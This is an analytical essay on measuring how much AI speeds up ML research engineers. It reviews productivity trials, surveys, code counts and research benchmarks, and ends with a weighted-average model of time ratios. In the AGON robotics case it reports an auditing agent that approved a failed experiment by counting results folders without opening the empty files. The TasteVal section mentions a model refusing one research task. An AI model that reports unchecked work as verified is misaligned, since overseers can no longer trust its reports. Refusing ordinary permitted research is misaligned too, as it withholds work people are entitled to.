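The freelancers, though, had twelve tests that showed them when their code worked. The engineer probably has no tests for her results table, and a wrong table looks much like a correct one. Suppose the three runs of the first schedule at the largest size would score 71, 70 and 63, an average of 68, but the third run crashes. If the script averages whatever scores it finds, the table shows 70.5. The second schedule scores 69, 70 and 71, so its average of 70 looks worse than the first schedule's when it is actually better. A tired engineer could write this faulty script in half an hour,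 and an AI tool could write it in a minute.

### What interrupts the work

A set exercise usually comes with a working environment, but in a real experiment, getting one can take much of the effort. For example, *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system in which AI agents develop ideas, run experiments and draft papers, while people choose the direction and write no code. In one robotics project, the agents trained a small program to choose which of several existing robot-control models should handle a task. Over three weeks, they went through 146 rounds of planning, coding and auditing, used about $2,000 of GPU time and wrote a 912-entry experiment log.

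The models came with incompatible checkpoint formats. Different versions of a software library read the statistics used to scale a model's inputs from different places. Some configuration files pointed to components that didn't exist, and the servers had different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running code on GPUs. Some jobs hung because of old lock files that the coding agent couldn't delete because it didn't have the password. One comparison failed 13 times on two servers before it produced valid data.

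The system wrote this case study itself, as a showcase, so the details deserve some caution, but they are fairly believable because most of them make the project look messy. Very little of the trouble came from writing new code, and a human engineer would have met the same checkpoints and servers. AI can still help with such problems, since the agents eventually got through them, but the time saved on a clean programming exercise doesn't show how much it helps.

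Sun and colleagues also describe habits that make current agents worse at this work than they might be. Agents kept using outdated versions of libraries even when the project's documentation named the correct one. One coding agent repeatedly failed to deploy a model until a person told it to read the manual, and then it succeeded at once. Agents would also submit a five-hour job without checking on it early, and learn only five hours later that it had crashed after five seconds.

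The more serious problem was that a broken harness and a bad model can produce the same score, which also makes training runs hard to debug. By the time the researchers added an auditing agent, the system had launched 69 evaluations in parallel. Nineteen had valid results above zero, and another 19 had scored zero for unknown reasons. An engineer who guesses wrong about the cause may drop a good idea or spend weeks repairing code that works.

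### Short-lived scripts and shared systems

If the engineer's one-off plotting script breaks next month, she can write another, but if she changes how the team's evaluation harness scores an unfinished answer, everyone's new results stop being comparable with their old ones, perhaps without anyone noticing. Shared harnesses and launch systems therefore need tests, review and knowledge of who relies on what. They are more like the mature libraries in METR's first trial than a greenfield exercise, which makes that trial's 19% slowdown more relevant to them, although it was measured with older AI tools.

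Figures for how ML research engineers divide their time between these two kinds of code are hard to find. Code can also move from one kind to the other, because scripts outlive their original purpose. Before the robotics project, the same system had spent 30 rounds on a related question, and the researchers ended that project without a paper. The project still left material for later work, including an evaluation harness that already ran on three server clusters. The standards for throwaway code would have been too lenient for that harness.

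Even a small piece of new code can mislead people for a long time. The program that chose between robot models silently used the strongest one when it wasn't confident in its choice. This raised its success rate, and for weeks the researchers treated the increase as evidence that choosing between models worked. They found the cause by tracing the code. The fallback was probably a few lines long, and an agent could have written it very quickly.

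### When is an analysis finished?

After the 18 runs, the engineer sees that the new schedule does worse at the largest size and wants to know why. She plots the loss for each run, reads some of the wrong answers and groups them by topic. Her analysis has no test to pass, so she might stop when she has an explanation that satisfies her, runs out of ideas or has a meeting.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found data analysis is more exploratory than ordinary programming, and that understanding the data matters more than delivering finished code. Data scientists in that research spoke of needing to have a conversation with their data, and wrote many scripts to be used only once.

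This makes a time ratio hard to interpret. If AI lets the engineer make a plot in one minute instead of three, she might make the same ten plots in a third of the time, or thirty plots in the same time. The ratio would be 0.33 in the first case and 1 in the second, even though AI sped up each plot equally and she learned more in the second.

Looking at more plots also gives her more chances to mistake noise for a real pattern. If each plot has a 5% chance of showing a striking pattern that is only noise, the chance of seeing at least one is about 40% for ten independent plots (1 − 0.95^10) and about 79% for thirty. She can test a pattern on fresh runs, but those take longer than the quick plots did.

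### A fast wrong answer

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals do a data-analysis task with an AI agent. The participants were five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers at a large technology company. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, which gave candidates several days and didn't allow AI. Participants had 30 minutes and used GitHub Copilot's agent mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

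Participants had to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The dataset didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a stand-in for the missing label (the answer a model learns to predict) and explain what their results could and couldn't show.

When the researchers gave an agent only the instructions, it made a mistake called label leakage, where information about the answer gets into the model's inputs. For example, someone might label every employee who attends few meetings and sends few emails as a leaver, then give the model each person's meetings and emails as inputs. The model could be more than 90% accurate just by rediscovering the labeling rule, without learning anything about who leaves.

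Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of the people who trained them noticed. Four of those 11 people were among the participants with the most data-science expertise, so expertise alone did not prevent the mistake. One data scientist with more than ten years' experience gave the whole task to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing their work. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said, adding that he usually worked this way.

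Participants who completed more of the task tended to understand their work less. Ma and colleagues asked participants about their own models afterwards and scored the answers. The seven who understood their work best had completed 30% of the required notebook on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding could be scored. Two designers produced complete notebooks but couldn't answer any of the questions about them. Those designers would have been the fastest participants, or close to it, in a trial that timed people until they had a working model and an accuracy figure.

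The study can't show how much time AI saved or whether it caused more leakage, because nobody did the main task without AI. People also miss errors on their own. In a follow-up exercise without AI, 20 participants reviewed a flawed analysis. It reported a correlation of almost exactly zero (−0.005) but still explained what a negative correlation would mean, and none of them pointed out the mistake.

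An ML research engineer would probably spot the missing label faster than a designer, but she can miss similar errors. For example, if the training data contains test questions, a model can score well by memorizing them, and the only possible sign in the results table is a surprisingly high score.

The 2024 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues is useful mainly for showing how often people stop too early. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did six tasks, two with each of three AI tools. One tool worked much like ChatGPT, and the other two broke the analysis into steps or phases that users could edit. The researchers altered the datasets until all three tools failed every task in ten test runs. For example, when asked for the best-rated Nivea products, the AI missed some of Nivea's sub-brands.

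Participants knew that their job was to find the AI's mistakes, but in 31 of 108 attempts (29%) they said they had finished while an error remained. A researcher then told them about the error, and all but seven attempts eventually succeeded within the 15-minute limit. Average times for the three tools were about 9, 10 and 11 minutes, with no significant difference. Participants always had AI, so these times don't show how long the tasks take without it. In real research, usually no one present knows the right answer, so those 31 wrong results might have gone into a report.

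### Trials with a no-AI condition

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues compared data analysis with and without AI. In spring 2024 they randomly assigned Boston Consulting Group consultants to use either ChatGPT with GPT-4 or web searches and sites such as Stack Overflow. Each consultant had up to 90 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen at random from three, and 487 people submitted both.

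The coding task was to clean and combine two datasets in Python. In the statistics task, participants checked a faulty AI-written analysis plan, interpreted plots and worked out why a model performed poorly. In the prediction task, they had to model football results and judge how predictable each match was. The table gives the average times and the gain in score over data scientists who did the tasks without AI.

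| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time ratio | Gain in score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 78.5 | 69.6 | 0.89 | 49 points |
| Statistics | 63.3 | 65.7 | 1.04, not significant | 20 points |
| Prediction | 68.5 | 54.0 | 0.79 | 18 points |

AI saved the most time on building a model and none on checking and interpreting analysis, which is probably closest to an engineer trying to understand her results. The comparison is confounded, though, because the researchers told participants not to paste the statistics questions into ChatGPT.

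The time ratio of 0.89 in the coding result suggests a small benefit from AI, but it probably hides most of the effect because the two groups handed in work of very different quality. Only five people with AI got the fully correct answer within 90 minutes, and nobody without AI did. If everyone had continued until the answer was right, the gap in time would probably have been much wider.

Most of these consultants had never programmed or knew only the basics, so their gains are a poor guide to an ML research engineer's. Those who already coded competently are a little more like one. Without AI they scored 56 points below the data scientists on the coding task, and with AI only 5 points below. But Wiles and colleagues didn't test deep learning or a project from start to finish, and the participants weren't analysing their own experiments.

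Professional researchers seem to have gained much less. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant or let ChatGPT lead with very little supervision. The teams tried to reproduce published results in social science and find errors in the code. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams 37%. ChatGPT gave the assisted teams no measurable advantage, and the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors.

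Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence on whether AI makes researchers worse at noticing mistakes, because the participants were qualified and it had a real no-AI condition. But the teams used models from early 2025 or before, since a first version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), already reported the same pattern. Today's agents can run and inspect code far better, and the researchers themselves call the result for AI-led teams a likely lower bound. Checking someone else's published analysis is also a better-defined task than exploring your own data.

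### Does a lower quality bar mean that AI helps more?

Trials on mature repositories may well understate how much AI helps with experiment code. When METR's agent passed the maintainers' tests, its work still lacked the test coverage, documentation and formatting that a library needs. An engineer writing a throwaway script can skip most of that, which leaves the part of the job that AI does fastest.

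But most of that agent's attempts failed the tests. Someone would notice such failures in a mature library, but some of them would produce an ordinary-looking number in a throwaway script with no tests. Later agents fail less often, though without tests researchers lack the evidence to tell how often. The newcomers' results in METR's second trial are another reason not to count on a large greenfield advantage.

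How much this matters depends on how much work an undetected error causes later. Suppose a results script takes two hours to write without AI and 40 minutes with it, a time ratio of 0.33. Suppose also that the script has a 5% chance of containing a serious error when the engineer writes it herself, and that an error adds ten hours of work once she discovers it. The expected time without AI is then 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 hours. These numbers are invented to illustrate how sensitive the ratio is to errors.

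| With AI | Chance of a serious error | Expected hours | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate | 5% | 1.17 | 0.47 |
| More errors | 15% | 2.17 | 0.87 |
| Many more errors | 20% | 2.67 | 1.07 |
| 30 minutes of checking brings errors back to 5% | 5% | 1.67 | 0.67 |

Checking is clearly worth it in this example if it works, but asking the agent to check itself may not be enough. Two participants in the hiring-test study did so, one by having agents criticise each other, and neither caught the leakage. The auditing agent in the robotics project did better, finding problems in all 105 of its reports. But it once approved a failed experiment because it counted the results folders without opening the files, which were empty. When the researchers gave the same material to a single fresh model, it spotted the error immediately.

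Running the harness on a model whose score is already known is an easy check that doesn't depend on AI's judgement. It would expose many faults in the scoring code, but not a hidden fallback in the new method or a pattern that came from noise.

It is uncertain whether AI raises the error rate. The consultants' work became more accurate with AI, but the researchers reproducing published results found fewer major errors when they used it. The most likely explanation is that AI makes people more accurate at work beyond their skills and can make skilled people check less carefully, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

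AI probably saves more time on plotting scripts than trials on mature libraries suggest, because the quality bar is lower and mistakes usually show up in the plot. The case is much weaker for evaluation harnesses and results tables, where an error can look like a finding. If the engineer's table favours the wrong learning-rate schedule and nobody notices, the error adds no hours to her timesheet, but the team trains its next large model with the worse schedule.

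## What has been measured on machine learning engineers themselves?

No published randomized trial seems to have measured how AI changes the time ML engineers or researchers take to do their own work. The closest is a small experiment in which five people reproduced results from published papers. Apart from a tiny vendor test, the other evidence on ML staff is their own estimates, records of their tasks and counts of the code they produce, none of which includes a no-AI condition.

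A laboratory may have run such a trial privately. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run, or were running, experiments on how AI affects human performance. Of the 16 experiments they discussed, nine were public and four were under review, but the interviewees didn't expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although the researchers tried several times to recruit from industry.

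### Reproducing results from papers

The closest experiment is in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, used the published code and data from 20 ML and social science papers to try to reproduce one result from each. Each person attempted ten papers, five with OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4 and five without generative AI. The team randomly assigned the papers and conditions.

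Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it (a time ratio of 0.47). The true difference was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did.

This ratio compares session lengths, not the time people spent working. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent completed the reproduction by itself after the person started it. The person could have spent most of such a session on something else, so a trial that measured only working time, as METR's first trial did, might have produced a ratio far below 0.47.

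Reproducing a paper's results overlaps with ML research engineering, since an engineer who wants to try another group's method must often first get unfamiliar code running. Participants said the agent helped most with setting up the software environment and running the code. But each paper gave the number they were trying to reach, and an engineer testing a new idea has no such target. The participants had also helped design the experiment, and they had no independent way to check whether a reproduction was correct. Nadgir and colleagues had too little data to tell whether AI helped equally with the ML and social science papers.

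*Up to 24% Faster* (Brychczynski, 2025) reports a test by the software vendor Janea Systems in which four ML engineers among 20 participants finished set tasks 24% faster with AI. Four people are too few to support a general figure.

### What technical workers report

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made a person's work, including by asking how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

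The two figures differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and gets no help from AI with the rest. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she could truthfully report a speedup of 3.9 times. But if the website barely matters to her project, she would never have built it by hand, and AI has added very little value.

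A threefold speedup means a time ratio of 0.33, lower than the 0.44 in the HTTP-server trial. Self-reports should be adjusted substantially, because developers in METR's first trial believed their time ratio was about 0.80 when it was 1.19, roughly 1.5 times their estimate. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same proportion, their true ratio would be about 0.50, which is still a large speedup. The error may be different for newer tools and other people.

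METR has doubts about the answers. Its staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. It also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

The sample also represents ML research engineers poorly. The 71 researchers make up a fifth of it, and the medians combine them with software engineers, academics, founders and managers. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. If heavy users were more likely to respond, the medians are too high. The survey measures what respondents believe AI has done for them and can't establish the actual effect, because each respondent compared a real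 month with an imagined one.

### Staff polls and code counts at Anthropic

Polls inside a laboratory at least cover the relevant people. Kwa reports that Anthropic's staff estimated a median fourfold increase in their output in March 2026. METR notes that earlier polls, in the safety reports for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each, while a later one, for Claude Mythos, had 130, who answered through Slack.

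METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents think about the tasks they now do with AI, including many they wouldn't have done before. This would inflate their answers, as in the website example. METR recommends asking about value instead, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the engineers.

Counts of merged code don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that its merged code per contributor was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The jump from 2.5 to 5.8 came when staff probably had access to Claude Mythos Preview. The timing makes AI the most likely explanation for much of the increase, since few other changes would triple output per person in six months. However, everyone at the company got better tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group.

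Even if AI caused the whole eightfold increase in code, research output may have risen less. Kwa's first concern is that AI writes longer code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed issues both with and without access to AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it, with a middle estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. After also adjusting for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, Kwa estimates that researchers' output increased by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08.

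AI also leads people to write code they could easily do without. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Such code could raise the count considerably while adding little to the research.

Another problem with the count is that it divides by everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If sales staff start writing small scripts, the average falls even though no engineer has slowed down, and it rises again if they stop. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have changed the result much.

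Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents raised the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5 times, though he says others at METR disagree. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. These claims are compatible because progress also depends on computing power, which AI coding tools don't increase. Under a formula Kwa takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 would multiply the overall pace of progress by only 1.77. None of these figures is a time ratio for an engineer's tasks, and we would need to know how her hours changed to convert them into one.

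### Task records from one model's development

*Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 task records from 56 staff who worked on Atria Dawn Preview, a language model for research and engineering. For each completed task that involved AI, participants estimated how long their own part would have taken without AI, at the same scope and quality, or answered that it would have been infeasible. The table shows the four categories closest to ML research engineering, with the two shortest time bands combined.

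| Type of task | Up to 2 hours without AI | 2 to 8 hours | More than 8 hours | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and infrastructure | 13% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Evaluation and quality checks | 22% | 24% | 21% | 33% |
| Rollout and training | 13% | 24% | 34% | 29% |
| Analysis and reporting | 16% | 35% | 28% | 21% |
| All tasks | 17% | 23% | 27% | 33% |

A rollout is a model's attempt at a task, usually made to produce training data. Training work doesn't look much less dependent on AI than the rest, which is slightly surprising given how hard training faults are to diagnose. But the percentages imply only about 38 rollout and training tasks and 43 analysis tasks, so the gap between 29% and 21% could easily be due to chance.

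These records are the closest thing to a task-level account of ML staff at their own jobs, but they can't be used to calculate a time ratio because *Atria Dawn* doesn't report how long the tasks took with AI. The estimates without AI are guesses, because nobody did the tasks that way. "Infeasible" could mean that the person lacked the skill or that the task would have taken too long to be worth doing. All 151 infeasible tasks came from 27 of the 56 participants, so the answer may have depended partly on how each person read the question.

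The records do suggest where people still spend effort. Human help overcame the difficulty in 76% of the 588 tasks where staff recalled one, most often by supplying missing context, diagnosing the problem or changing the method. If an engineer has to find out why an agent's training run failed, that time offsets some of the time saved on typing.

### Pull requests in vLLM and SGLang

Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, counted 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running trained language models efficiently for many users. These projects are closer to a laboratory's infrastructure than most of those in METR's first trial, although they serve models rather than train them.

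The table compares monthly averages from each project's early months with those from January 2025 to June 2026, when coding agents became common. Pull requests per author is the ratio of the two rows above it, so it is approximate.

| | vLLM, February to September 2023 | vLLM, 2025–2026 | SGLang, January to May 2024 | SGLang, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per month | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
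| Authors per month | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
| Pull requests per author | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Median lines added per pull request | 18 | 19 | 26 | 22 |

The number of pull requests grew about 21-fold in vLLM and 18-fold in SGLang, mostly because more people submitted them. Li and colleagues describe the number of pull requests per author as stable.

The average number of pull requests per author can stay flat even if AI makes individual developers more productive, because newcomers lower the average. In the later period, about 40% of each month's authors were new to the project, and newcomers probably submit only one or two changes. For example, a project might start with ten regular developers who each submit three pull requests a month, and later have 100 regulars who submit six each and 150 newcomers who submit one each. Each regular's output would have doubled, but the average would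 still be 750/250 = 3.

Review delays could also hide a gain, because a count of merged work misses the changes still waiting. In vLLM, the ratio of merged to newly opened pull requests fell from 0.69 to 0.54 as agents spread, so developers were submitting changes faster than the project accepted them.

The growth in authors isn't good evidence of an AI effect either. AI may have made it easier for newcomers to contribute, but demand for software that runs language models also soared in these years. Li and colleagues had no comparison group and make no causal claim about AI tools. They attribute the growth overwhelmingly to humans because bot accounts submitted fewer than 0.2% of merged pull requests. That figure is weak evidence about AI's role, since engineers may well submit agent-written changes from their own accounts. They acknowledge that the data don't show which changes AI wrote.

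A better design, which Li and colleagues suggest for future work, would compare teams that adopted AI tools at different times. Researchers would need to know when each team started using the tools, and the study would still measure output instead of task time.

### Work that laboratories keep secret

Outside researchers can't easily run a trial on engineers at frontier labs because the code, experiments and results are confidential. In METR's first trial, task descriptions could be short, and the instructions reproduced in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* told developers that the experimenter didn't need to understand them. A lab could use the same method internally, keep its task descriptions private and publish only the times and broad types of task.

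*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and independent organisations start tracking 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research. One is a randomized trial that compares people working alone, AI working alone and people working with AI on research tasks. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as moderate because recruiting skilled participants is expensive and someone has to design the rules for how people and AI work together. They consider staff surveys and ordinary AI evaluations more straightforward for companies.

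Companies may not want to publish these trials even if they run them. Chan and colleagues point out that if people with AI far outperformed AI alone, this could undermine marketing claims about agents, while the opposite result could alarm the public about jobs or loss of control. They suggest that companies could share sensitive measures only with auditors or government officials. This would protect secrets, but other researchers couldn't check the trials. If a company reported a time ratio of 0.5 without its task mix, outsiders couldn't tell whether the trial had involved fixing training faults or writing plotting scripts.

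The trials that Chan and colleagues propose also sacrifice realism, because participants would do evaluation tasks instead of their own work. Chan and colleagues say such tasks miss features like ambiguous goals, long timescales and coordination between projects. They also propose software that automatically records how researchers divide their time, which would help correct for this by showing how common each type of task is in practice.

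### Costly computing and noisy results

If engineers did their own work in a trial, the company would pay for most of the experiments anyway. The extra cost would come from processors sitting idle when engineers worked more slowly without AI. A set task needs less computing per attempt, but every participant repeats the same experiments, and none of the results help build a model.

Long tasks make a trial expensive even before computing costs. About three-quarters of the Atria Dawn tasks that staff thought feasible without AI would have taken more than two hours, and METR aimed to keep tasks under that length in its first trial. Staff chose the Atria Dawn tasks with AI available, so the tasks may be larger than those staff would have chosen without it.

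METR's first trial gives a rough idea of how many tasks a trial needs. Its confidence interval implies that, after adjusting for forecast difficulty, the logarithm of task time had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With that much variation, the standard formula gives about 240 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving. At two hours each, these would take about 480 hours. If ML tasks took 16 hours each, 240 of them would take about 3,800 hours, or two years of one person's full-time work. If the standard deviation were 1, the trial would need about 630 of these 16-hour tasks, or five years of work.

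A large effect is much easier to detect. If AI cut task time to a third, as METR's median respondent believed, about 30 tasks would probably be enough to detect the speedup, even with the noisier times. A laboratory whose staff work three or four times as fast with AI could therefore confirm a large speedup with a small trial. Thirty tasks couldn't show whether AI helped less with debugging than with new code, but they could rule out that it hardly helped at all.

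### Fixed research tasks

One way to limit the cost is to give everyone the same research problem and a fixed budget, then compare their results. The problems could come from METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) or from *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research judgement. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia GPU.

| | RE-Bench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 7 | 8 |
| Computing | 1 to 6 H100s | One H100 for up to 40 hours |
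| Time allowed | 8 hours per human attempt | Up to 120 hours |
| Human experts | 61, who made 71 attempts | 24, with at least two per task |
| Who writes the code | The expert, from a starting solution | An AI agent |
| Measure | Score on the task | Computing needed to reach a given score |

RE-Bench tasks include making GPU code run faster and fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions. Participants can score their progress, which removes much of the uncertainty about when the work is finished. The experts found the tasks hard but manageable. They earned some score in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

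The results also depended on the time limit. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents ran older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, so we can infer little about current agents from the size of either gap. But the reversal suggests that a trial with short tasks could give a misleading picture of work that takes days.

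TasteVal keeps the longer timescale, but an agent does the programming, even for human experts. It measures how much computing each participant needs to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, measured against the best expert attempt on each task.

The 95% interval for that figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, even though the model made six attempts at each of the seven tasks it did not refuse. It would be hard to get even that precision from human attempts, because the experts' attempts cost about 30 times as much on average as the model's, and most tasks would probably need many more than two or three people.

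Neither benchmark is a developer trial, because both compare human experts to AI systems rather than people with AI to people without it. Researchers could turn RE-Bench into one by randomly deciding which experts may use AI tools. In TasteVal, the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Letting half of them use it would test whether AI improves research judgement, which the trials of coding exercises barely measure.

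Both would still omit a large part of the job. Wijk and colleagues say their tasks are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and faster feedback. TasteVal's developers chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback. Its experts also don't have to debug their own code, which may take up more of an engineer's time than writing it. A run on 1,000 GPUs would use up TasteVal's entire computing budget in under three minutes. Participants have only one GPU, so they never encounter the faults that occur when many processors have to stay synchronized.

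### Few people to recruit

Even a well-funded trial may struggle to find participants, because very few people train frontier models and most of them work for a handful of companies. TasteVal partly solved this problem by paying people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. But engineers solving set problems outside their laboratory don't have the codebase and colleagues they have known for years. Familiarity with the code seems to have contributed to the slowdown in METR's first trial, so an outside trial might overestimate how much AI helps engineers with systems they know well.

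Randomizing tasks instead of people makes better use of a small group. If 20 engineers each list 12 tasks, which are randomly split between AI and no AI, every engineer works in both conditions and can be compared with herself. If the trial instead assigns ten engineers to AI and ten to no AI, one unusually fast person can distort the result. But the 240 tasks still provide evidence about only 20 people, and if they all belong to one team, the result may not apply even to the rest of the company.

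Colleagues also affect each other's work. An engineer in the no-AI condition might follow the rules and still benefit from AI, for example by using an evaluation harness that an agent wrote for a teammate. Paskov and colleagues describe this kind of leakage as a general difficulty in trials of AI. Separating the two groups completely would reduce it, but the no-AI engineers would then be working in a laboratory unlike any that exists now.

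### Staff who won't work without AI

In the Atria Dawn records, 96.5% of tasks with a clear answer about AI use involved AI. People who work this way may refuse to work without AI on half their tasks, as many developers did in METR's second trial. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR lists six other ways to study productivity. The table adds what each would sacrifice if researchers used it to study ML engineers.

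| Approach | Why it might help | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept the no-AI condition | Projects that take weeks, and a normal working routine |
| Data from everyday AI use | Nobody has to stop using AI | A controlled comparison |
| Questionnaires and time-use studies | They are cheap and can cover private work | Measured task times without AI |
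| Fixed tasks | Participants can't withhold tasks that AI does well | Familiar code and the engineer's own choice of problem |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No person has to work without AI | The interaction between engineer and AI |
| Assigning each person to AI or no AI for all tasks | Nobody has a reason to save certain tasks for AI | Precision, and people who refuse to risk the no-AI condition |

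Higher pay would probably help, and METR's survey gives a rough idea of how much might be enough. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. At that rate, an engineer earning $30,000 a month might accept about $8,700 to go without them, and paying 20 engineers would cost $174,000. A large laboratory could afford that, but the answers were hypothetical and METR calls this evidence weak. The company would also lose any extra work those engineers would have done with AI, which could easily be worth more than the payments.

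METR suggests that a future survey actually take away some respondents' AI access for a month, instead of only asking them about it. The main purpose would be to learn how much people value the tools. But if METR chose those respondents at random from everyone who agreed, and recorded what both they and those who kept access did, the survey could also serve as a small trial.

A laboratory could also introduce a new tool gradually, which is one of the solutions Paskov and colleagues propose. For example, it could give a new agent to a randomly chosen half of its teams while the others keep the old agent for six weeks. Far fewer people should refuse to take part, because nobody has to work without AI. But the result would show only how much better the new agent is than the old one. If the new agent cuts task time by another 10%, the laboratory still doesn't know how long the work would take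 without AI.

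## How much could the mismatch change the measured effect?

In an invented but fairly plausible example, replacing a developer trial's task mix with an ML research engineer's moves the time ratio from 1.00 to somewhere between 0.71 and 0.99. The range is this wide only because we don't know how much AI helps with debugging training runs. The calculation is a weighted average, so anyone with better numbers can redo it.

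### A weighted average of time ratios

Suppose some work takes T hours without AI, and one type of task accounts for a share w₁ of those hours. That type takes w₁T hours without AI and r₁w₁T hours with it, where r₁ is its time ratio. Adding up all the types and dividing by T gives the overall time ratio:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + ...

The shares add up to 1. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a technical note published by METR, uses the reciprocal of R. It defines "uplift on old tasks" as the time that people's pre-AI tasks took without AI divided by the time the same tasks take with it, so an R of 0.80 is an uplift of 1.25.

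The weights are shares of time, and weighting by number of tasks instead can give a very different R. Say an engineer makes nine 20-minute fixes and does one seven-hour investigation, and AI halves the time the fixes take but doesn't speed up the investigation. The fixes are 90% of the tasks but only 30% of the hours, so R is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85. Weighting by number of tasks would give 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

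METR's 19% slowdown is not quite an R in this sense, because its regression uses the logarithm of task time and so gives a 20-minute issue about as much influence as a four-hour one.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A trial's tasks are 80% scoped issues, on which AI slows developers down (r = 1.10), and 20% exploratory work, on which it speeds them up a lot (r = 0.60). The overall ratio is 0.80 × 1.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 1.00, so the trial would show no overall effect of AI.

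An ML research engineer spends 30% of her time on scoped issues, 30% on exploratory work and 40% on debugging training runs. Her ratio is

R = 0.30 × 1.10 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40x = 0.51 + 0.40x

where x is the time ratio for debugging runs. The trial can't supply x, because none of its tasks involved a training run, and reweighting can't add a missing type. Someone might try to avoid the problem by leaving debugging out and rescaling the other two types, which gives 0.51/0.60 = 0.85. That amounts to assuming x = 0.85 without saying so.

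If x lies between 0.5 and 1.2, R lies between 0.71 and 0.99. The limits on x are guesses, though they are close to the lowest and highest ratios found in experiments on somewhat similar work: 0.47 when data scientists reproduced published results, and 1.19 in METR's first trial. The 40% share is also a guess. The table varies x and this share, and always splits the rest of the engineer's time equally between scoped and exploratory work.

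| Share of time spent debugging runs | x = 0.5 | x = 0.85 | x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.06 |

In nearly every cell, the trial's 1.00 understates how much AI helps this engineer, mostly because I gave exploratory work such a low ratio. That ratio may be too low, since Boston Consulting Group consultants took about as long to check and interpret analyses with AI as without it. If exploratory work had the same ratio as scoped issues, 1.10, the trial would measure 1.10 and the engineer's range would be 0.86 to 1.14, so the trial could either understate or overstate how much AI helps.

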